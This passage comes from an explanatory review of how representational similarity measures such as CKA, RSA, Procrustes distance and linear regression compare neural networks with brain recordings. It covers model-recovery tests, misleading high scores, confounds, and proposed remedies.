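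Ordinary training rarely reaches these solutions, possibly because it is biased toward small weights. In *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) studied a network that only has to report a number after a delay. The solution with the smallest weights keeps the number in one persistent pattern, much like a line of fixed points. Training from small starting weights leads to nearly the same solution. The shared fixed points of 2019 may therefore result partly from this bias, and not only from the requirements of the tasks.

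A network that minimises its total activity uses a different mechanism, passing a faint copy of the number along a chain of units that amplify it just before the report. If total activity is the squared size of the network's state added up over time, a single pattern that decays at the best possible rate has a total activity of $e\tau$ for a delay $\tau$, while a long chain of $N$ units can reduce this to about $\pi\tau/N$. With a delay of 5 and 100 units, the totals are 13.6 and 0.16. However, the chain needs much larger weights and amplifies noise along with the number.

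Brains may have to limit both activity and noise. Qian and Pehlevan found that a compromise between these two constraints gave the closest match to recordings from a premotor area during a memory task. In those recordings, patterns with little variance strongly influenced behaviour, and PCA and SVCCA discard such patterns first. Other recordings also suggest that standard training produces too narrow a range of solutions. The 2025 paper cites work by Pagan and co-workers on a context-dependent decision task, in which a large population of trained networks occupied only one small region of the range of solutions compatible with the neural data.

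## Tests in which the right answer is known

Researchers can test a scoring method by treating the activity of an artificial network whose design they know as if it were a neural recording. They then score several candidate networks against it, including one with the same design, which should get the highest score. This kind of test is called model recovery. In other tests, researchers build two systems that work in different ways and check whether the score is low.

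Most of these tests are easier than a comparison with neural recordings, because artificial units have no measurement noise and one of the candidates is correct. In a real comparison, no candidate is an exact model of the brain. A method that fails these tests is therefore unlikely to do better on recordings.

### One network in place of the brain

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, started from the finding that networks with very different designs predicted the Brain-Score recordings of monkey visual cortex almost equally well. The standard deviation across networks was only 0.016 for IT and 0.023 for V4. Either the designs are equally good models, or the method cannot tell them apart.

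The team used six networks. Three were convolutional (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), and one, CORnet-S, had recurrent connections. The fifth was a transformer, which uses an operation called attention to combine information from all parts of the image. The last, MLP-Mixer, alternates between mixing information across image patches and across features. Each network served as the target in turn. The matching candidate had the same architecture and training images but different random starting weights, except for MLP-Mixer, where the weights were also the same. The team sampled 3,000 units from each target layer and showed the networks the 3,200 object pictures used in the monkey IT recordings.

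With cross-validated linear regression, the right network had the highest score for most target layers. But for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a wrong network scored higher. For example, some of ResNet18's activity best matched CORnet-S, a recurrent network. A neuroscientist with such a result might conclude that a brain area has recurrent connections when it has none. In other layers, the right network's lead was not statistically significant. CKA gave the right network the highest score for every target, although some wrong networks came close. The right network's lead under CKA was larger with all of a layer's units than with 3,000.

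The choice of pictures also mattered. Han and colleagues measured how clearly the right network stood out with an index,

$$\frac{s_{\text{right}} - \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{right}} + \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}},$$

where $\bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average score of the wrong networks. If the right network scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.14. Pictures of textures and noise gave a lower index than pictures of objects or ordinary photographs, even for early layers. This is a concern because Brain-Score uses these textures to test models of V1 and V2. But there were only 135 textures and at least 3,000 pictures of every other kind, so the lower index could partly come from having fewer pictures.

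Neuroscientists usually want to know whether the brain follows a general principle, such as using something like attention, rather than whether it matches one particular network. The team therefore scored 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers against three new targets, excluding each target's own architecture from the candidates. In many layers, the scores of the two classes did not differ significantly.

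| Target | Layers | Layers without a significant difference, CKA | Layers without a significant difference, regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 24 | 7 | 1 |

Scores also varied widely within each class, so a study with only a few candidate networks could pick the wrong class, depending on which networks it included. CKA had been better than regression at identifying the exact architecture, but it was no better at identifying the class.

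Han and colleagues also report that AlexNet predicts the monkey recordings about as well as it predicts another AlexNet. The two scores are only roughly comparable, because Brain-Score corrects for noise in the recordings. But if a network of exactly the right design would score no higher than AlexNet does now, researchers could not identify it by a high regression score.

### When every candidate can adjust

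Real data are noisy, and regression reweights each candidate model's features to fit them. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) tested the effect of this flexibility with realistic noise. It used human similarity judgements instead of neural recordings because judgements are easier to simulate faithfully. In the original experiment, people saw three photographs of objects from a set of 1,854 and chose the odd one out. The data set has about 4.7 million choices.

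To predict these choices, the researchers multiplied a network's response matrix $X$ by a fitted matrix $W$. The similarity $S_{ij}$ of two pictures is the dot product of their transformed responses, and the probability that a person picks $a$ from the pictures $a$, $b$ and $c$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T} + e^{S_{ac}/T} + e^{S_{bc}/T}}.$$

The more similar $b$ and $c$ are, the more likely $a$ is to be the odd one out. The constant $T$ sets how random the choices are. Avitan and Golan adjusted $T$ until the simulated choices were as variable as human ones, which agree with the majority 67.8% of the time.

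They fitted 20 networks to the human data, then used each one to generate artificial choices. For each set of artificial choices, they fitted a new $W$ for all 20 networks, including the one that had generated the set, and tested how well each network predicted choices about new pictures. The generating network should have predicted best, but with a few thousand choices it did so less than 20% of the time, where guessing would give 5%. With 100,000 choices it predicted best less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million, less than 80% of the time. Reducing every network to 500 principal components, so that all had equally many weights to fit, did not help.

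The errors were systematic. A version of CLIP trained to match images with captions was often the best match for choices that other networks had generated. Networks that needed a large transformation to fit the human data were the hardest to recover, probably because fitting to the same human judgements makes all the networks more alike. A network that starts far from those judgements must then relearn its large transformation from noisy choices, while one that starts nearby has less to learn. The fitting penalty adds to this disadvantage because it favours a $W$ that leaves the network's original similarities unchanged.

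Less flexible fitting made the right network easier to identify but made all the predictions less accurate. On the real human choices, the most flexible fitting gave the best predictions. Several networks then came close to the noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than the rest. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would choose the most flexible fitting, although it is the worst for telling networks apart.

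Avitan and Golan warn that the problem may be larger or smaller for neural data, where each picture gives many continuous responses instead of one choice out of three. The same trade-off could still affect linear predictivity, which also fits many weights for each network.

### Noise optimised to score well

Model recovery shows whether the right network scores highest, but not what a score of 0.8, for example, implies about a network's activity. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this question without candidate networks. They filled a table with random numbers and repeatedly adjusted them to raise the table's similarity score with a monkey recording. As the score rose, they checked whether a linear decoder could extract the task variable from the artificial data, and how much of each of the recording's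 principal components the data captured.

This test used recordings from five experiments. Two came from frontal areas of monkeys that judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots, depending on a cue. The other three came from motor cortex during centre-out reaches, from inferior temporal cortex (IT), and from V1 and V2.

What counted as a good score depended on the measure and the recording. For each measure, the team noted the score at which the decoder reached 90% of its above-chance accuracy with the real neurons. In the recording from prefrontal cortex, this score ranged from less than 0.5 to almost 1 across measures. For one measure based on Procrustes distance, a score of about 0.5 was enough for prefrontal cortex, but the frontal eye field, an area that controls eye movements, required more than 0.8.

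Some scores were very high even though little of the relevant information was present. In the frontal eye field, CKA and unpenalised regression scores both approached 1 while the decoder was still less accurate than it was with real neurons at identifying whether the monkey was attending to colour or motion. Cross-validated ridge regression had the same problem at some penalty strengths.

The main reason is that task information can lie in components with little variance. Suppose a system is identical to the recording except that noise of equal variance replaces its $k$-th principal component. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of component $i$, the scores are approximately

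$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx 1 - \frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}, \qquad \cos\theta \approx 1 - \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i\lambda_i},$$

where $\cos\theta$ is the Procrustes cosine. Cloos and colleagues also use the angle itself, rescaled to $1 - 2\theta/\pi$ so that 1 is a perfect match. The table applies these formulas to a system with just two signals, one of which noise replaces. The last column adds CCA, which the team did not test.

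| Variance of the lost signal | Linear CKA | Procrustes cosine | Rescaled angle | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.988 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.5 |

If the animal's decision depends on a signal that accounts for 1% of the variance, a system that lacks this signal still has a CKA of 0.9999. The CCA score drops clearly, but it would drop just as far if the lost signal were noise.

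When the researchers replaced a recording with random data that had the same variances, each component still emerged at nearly the same score. What a score implies about the components therefore depends largely on how variance is distributed in the recording. That distribution differs between brain areas and tasks, so a threshold from one study cannot be assumed to apply to another.

The team also trained recurrent networks on the two moving-dot tasks and compared them with the recordings. The choice of measure changed which networks scored as most similar to the neurons. It even changed whether the networks did better than a simple baseline, which keeps each neuron's average time course and removes every difference between conditions.

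These experiments show what kinds of data can reach a given score, and trained networks may produce only a small part of that range. Unlike optimised noise, a network that performs the task must encode the task variable somewhere. The order in which components emerged could also depend partly on the optimisation method.

### Objects recognised by a single pixel

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tested networks that perform a task by a method no animal would use. They gave each category of picture its own marker, such as one pixel at a fixed location, so a network could classify a picture from the marker alone.

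A simpler example shows why this might make RSA scores misleading. Suppose one system measures the distance between two stimuli, while another measures only the angle between them as seen from the origin. Stimuli clustered around the points (1, 8) and (8, 1) are far apart and lie in different directions, so both systems separate the clusters and the RSA score is high. Clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8) are also far apart but lie in the same direction, so only the first system separates them. The RSA score is now low, although only the stimuli have changed.

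For the first experiment with pictures, the team trained a VGG16 normally on ten categories and measured the distances between its responses to them. They then chose ten pixel locations, one for each category, whose distances from one another followed the same pattern. If the normal network responded similarly to cats and dogs, for example, the cat pixel and the dog pixel were close together. A second VGG16, trained on pictures marked with their category's pixel, became completely dependent on the pixel, classifying marked pictures perfectly but performing near chance on unmarked ones. Yet on marked pictures, its RSA score with the normal network was close to the score between two normal networks. The score was much lower with other arrangements of the pixels or without them.

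Dujmović and colleagues then used recordings from monkey IT in place of the normal network. The marker was a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels, placed so that the distances between patches followed the distances between IT's average responses to eight categories. The network that relied on the patch matched IT as well as a network trained on ImageNet and then on the unmarked pictures.

In both experiments the researchers copied the distances from the system they wanted to match, and confounds in real photographs might not correspond so closely to those distances. To address this objection, the last experiment used the 92 pictures from the 2008 comparison of monkey and human IT, and the team placed pixels according to the ordinary hierarchy of categories, without using the brain data. Pixels for animate things were closer to one another than to those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were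 closer to each other than to those for bodies. The network with pixels placed this way matched human IT as well as a normally trained network did, and better than one with randomly placed pixels.

Any feature that follows this hierarchy could therefore produce a similar score. Real features such as texture and colour probably follow it to some extent, since cats look more like dogs than like ships in many ways. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences from RSA are probable, not just possible, but concede that they have not shown such a confound behind any published result. Their experiments do not reproduce an ordinary confound, which would be present in the pictures for both systems, because the animals and people had seen only unmarked pictures. A marker that identifies only the category also cannot explain why distances within categories matched between monkeys and people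 in the 2008 study. Testing networks on those distances separately would be a useful check.

### The same distances from different units

Bertram and colleagues had found that units in the foundation model for mouse vision form clusters of near-duplicates, whereas neurons in V1 vary smoothly. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tested whether common measures detect such a difference. They trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. For half of the networks, they added a term to the training objective that made units with the same preferred digit respond alike, which divided the units into groups specialised for different digits.

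The team compared 20 networks of each kind with the ordinary ones. The last row measures how similarly the units are arranged when each unit is a point and units with similar response profiles lie close together.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialist units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes $R^2$ | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Arrangement of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

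Both kinds of network recognised about 98.5% of digits. The specialist networks were less accurate on heavily blurred digits (28.2% against 31.8%), and their units connected more strongly within groups that preferred the same digit. Only the difference in connection strength was significant.

CKA and Procrustes distance cannot detect some differences of this kind because they are invariant to rotation. Two units that carry $s$ and $t$ give the same distances between stimuli as two that carry $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s-t)/\sqrt{2}$, even though each unit in the first pair carries only one signal and each unit in the second carries a mixture of both. CCA misses this difference too. How the signals are divided among units may not matter if a downstream area reads the whole population, but it does matter to anyone who wants to infer the circuit.

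Bertram and colleagues also found that as few as 5% of the neurons in recordings from mouse retina and V1, if well chosen, could almost reproduce the full population's scores. For RSA and CKA, a random 5% was enough. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that small samples make CKA too low, but the small groups here belonged to the population they were compared with, whereas comparisons between a brain and a network use separate sets of units. Simple moving stimuli may also evoke activity with few dimensions, which a small sample can capture.

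### Separating families of networks

The measures have different weaknesses, so researchers need a way to choose between them. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) proposed judging a measure by how well it groups related networks. By this standard, a good measure gives two networks from the same family a higher score than two from different families. The paper compared 35 networks from six families, all trained on ImageNet. Four of the families were convolutional networks and transformers, trained with or without labels, and the other two were newer designs that combine features of both.

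| Measure | Silhouette score | Separation in standard deviations ($d'$) | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.56 | 3.95 | 0.926 |
| Soft matching | 0.29 | 3.59 | 0.899 |
| Procrustes | 0.21 | 3.03 | 0.898 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.13 | 2.02 | 0.814 |

The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen pair from the same family scores higher than a randomly chosen pair from different families. Among the three methods that fit a mapping, the stricter ones separated families better, which is consistent with Avitan and Golan's results. RSA, which doesn't fit a mapping, ranked first on all three criteria.

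The size of RSA's lead is less certain, because silhouette scores depend on the relative sizes of the distances between networks as well as their order. Squaring all the distances, for example, would raise a score of 0.5 to about 0.75 without changing which networks are closest. Squaring would not change the area under the curve, and by that measure RSA leads soft matching by only 0.03.

A larger problem is that a neuroscientist may not want to separate networks by family. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that networks from different families sometimes develop similar representations, in which case a good measure should not separate them. For example, on the thousands of recurrent networks trained on the same tasks, SVCCA would do well by the family criterion and the comparison of fixed points would do badly, although the fixed points are more informative about how the networks solve the task.

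The criterion suits a researcher who wants to know which architecture produced some activity. If the question is about computation, the test networks should differ in a computation the researcher already understands, and the measure should separate them by that computation, regardless of architecture. A researcher can also damage a network and check whether the score falls along with its performance. Cloos and colleagues describe a study in which Ding and colleagues removed principal components from trained networks. CKA responded mainly to the loss of the largest components, while Procrustes distance tracked the effect on performance more reliably.

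### When similar activity implies similar function

Two theoretical papers seem to disagree about whether similar activity implies similar function. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, found that either can occur without the other. They analysed linear networks with two layers of weights and ran simulations of nonlinear ones. In a linear network, the first weights turn the input $x$ into hidden activity $h = W_1x$, and the second weights turn this into the output $W_2h$. For any invertible matrix $G$,

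$$W_2W_1 = (W_2G^{-1})(GW_1),$$

so the hidden activity can change from $h$ to $Gh$ without any effect on the output.

Suppose two networks each receive two uncorrelated signals $a$ and $b$ of variance 1 and have to reproduce both. One network could carry $3a$ and $b/3$ in its hidden layer and the other $a/3$ and $3b$, with output weights that undo the scaling. They compute the same function, but their linear CKA is 0.02. Conversely, if both networks carry $a$ and $b$ in their hidden layers, but one outputs $a+b$ and the other $a-b$, their hidden activity is identical by every measure while their outputs are uncorrelated.

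Braun and colleagues also found that networks have much less freedom if they must tolerate noise in their weights. In the same example, if every weight has a random error of small variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of the output is about $36\sigma^2$ for either lopsided network, but only $8\sigma^2$ for a network that carries $a$ and $b$ at equal strength. The best networks for this task all carry the two signals this way, up to a rotation, so linear CKA between any two of them is 1. If unreliable synapses constrain brains similarly, a match in geometry would be evidence that the network and the brain not only compute the same function but do so with the same robust solution.

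In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, though not the reverse. They treat two systems as representationally similar if a permitted type of mapping, such as a linear one, can reconstruct each system's activity from the other's. Two systems are functionally similar for a task if either system's activity, after such a mapping, can replace the other's without loss of performance. Researchers can test functional similarity by "stitching", or connecting the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a fitted map.

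Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of function. If function means what a network outputs, the networks that output $a+b$ and $a-b$ have different functions. But they are functionally similar in Almudévar and Ortega's sense, because the last layer of either network would work equally well on the other's hidden activity. Similarly, a match between a network and one recorded brain area doesn't show what downstream areas do with the activity.

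The guarantee also requires a perfect match. In the earlier example of two systems that carry $(3a, b)$ and $(3a, c)$, linear CKA is 0.988, but a task that depends on $b$ would fail on the second system because nothing can recover $b$ from it. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained networks. A stitched network was almost certain to keep more than 95% of the original accuracy only when the similarity score was close to 1. Scores between brains and networks are rarely that high.

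The proofs assume that a system always responds the same way to the same input, but neurons do not. They also cover only the inputs compared, so the network that relied on a white patch could match a normal network's activity on pictures with the patch and still behave differently on pictures without it.

Two networks can do a task equally well without having matching activity, because they can keep different details that are irrelevant to the task. How much they can differ depends on the task. Almudévar and Ortega prove that systems that are interchangeable for a detailed task are also interchangeable for any coarser version of it. In their experiments, networks trained to recognise 100 classes of object were almost always at least as interchangeable for sorting the objects into 20 broader groups as they were for the original task. Matching behaviour on a coarse task is therefore weak evidence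 of matching activity. This fits the variety of solutions among recurrent networks with loosely constrained outputs.

### Better stimuli, stricter mappings and several measures

None of these critics wants to abandon similarity scores. Dujmović and colleagues still recommend RSA for testing a specific hypothesis, for example by comparing a brain area's distances with those expected if the area responded only to brightness. Bertram and colleagues think the usual measures are informative about what a decoder could read from a population's activity. The proposed improvements address different weaknesses.

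Researchers can search for the pictures on which the candidate networks disagree most and record the brain's responses to them. Pictures for which two networks make the same prediction cannot help to choose between them, however many a study includes. Han and colleagues suggest designing stimuli to test an architectural principle directly. To find out whether connections are local, for instance, an experimenter could check whether one part of an image affects the response to another part far from it. Stimuli can also be chosen to test for confounds like the white patch. A picture of a cat with a ship's marker would distinguish a network that recognises cats from one that relies on the marker.

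Stricter mappings reduce the freedom that made the right network hard to identify in Avitan and Golan's simulations. They suggest allowing the mapping only the flexibility needed to match one individual with another, or forbidding negative values in the transformed responses so that features cannot cancel out. But such limits do not protect against confounds. RSA has no fitted mapping, yet it still found a match between monkey IT and the network that relied on a patch.

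Dujmović and colleagues also advise using several kinds of measure together. This helps only if the measures have different weaknesses. RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance all missed the specialist units in the digit networks, so agreement among the three would have been misleading. When Cloos and colleagues optimised artificial data for two scores at once, they found that a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA score, but not the reverse, so adding CKA to a good Procrustes result provides little new evidence. A decoder for the task variable, or a comparison of individual units' responses, would add more.

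Researchers can also run a model-recovery test before they interpret their own scores. They would simulate recordings from each candidate model in turn, with the same number of units, trials and stimuli as the real recording and a realistic amount of noise, and check whether the model that generated the data scores highest. If it does so only 60% of the time, a narrow lead on the real data means little. The recurrent and externally driven models of motor cortex that Bachschmid-Romano and colleagues compared would suit a first test. If the recurrent model also scored higher on artificial recordings from the externally driven model, the recurrent model's lead of 0.08 on the real recordings would be no evidence for recurrence.
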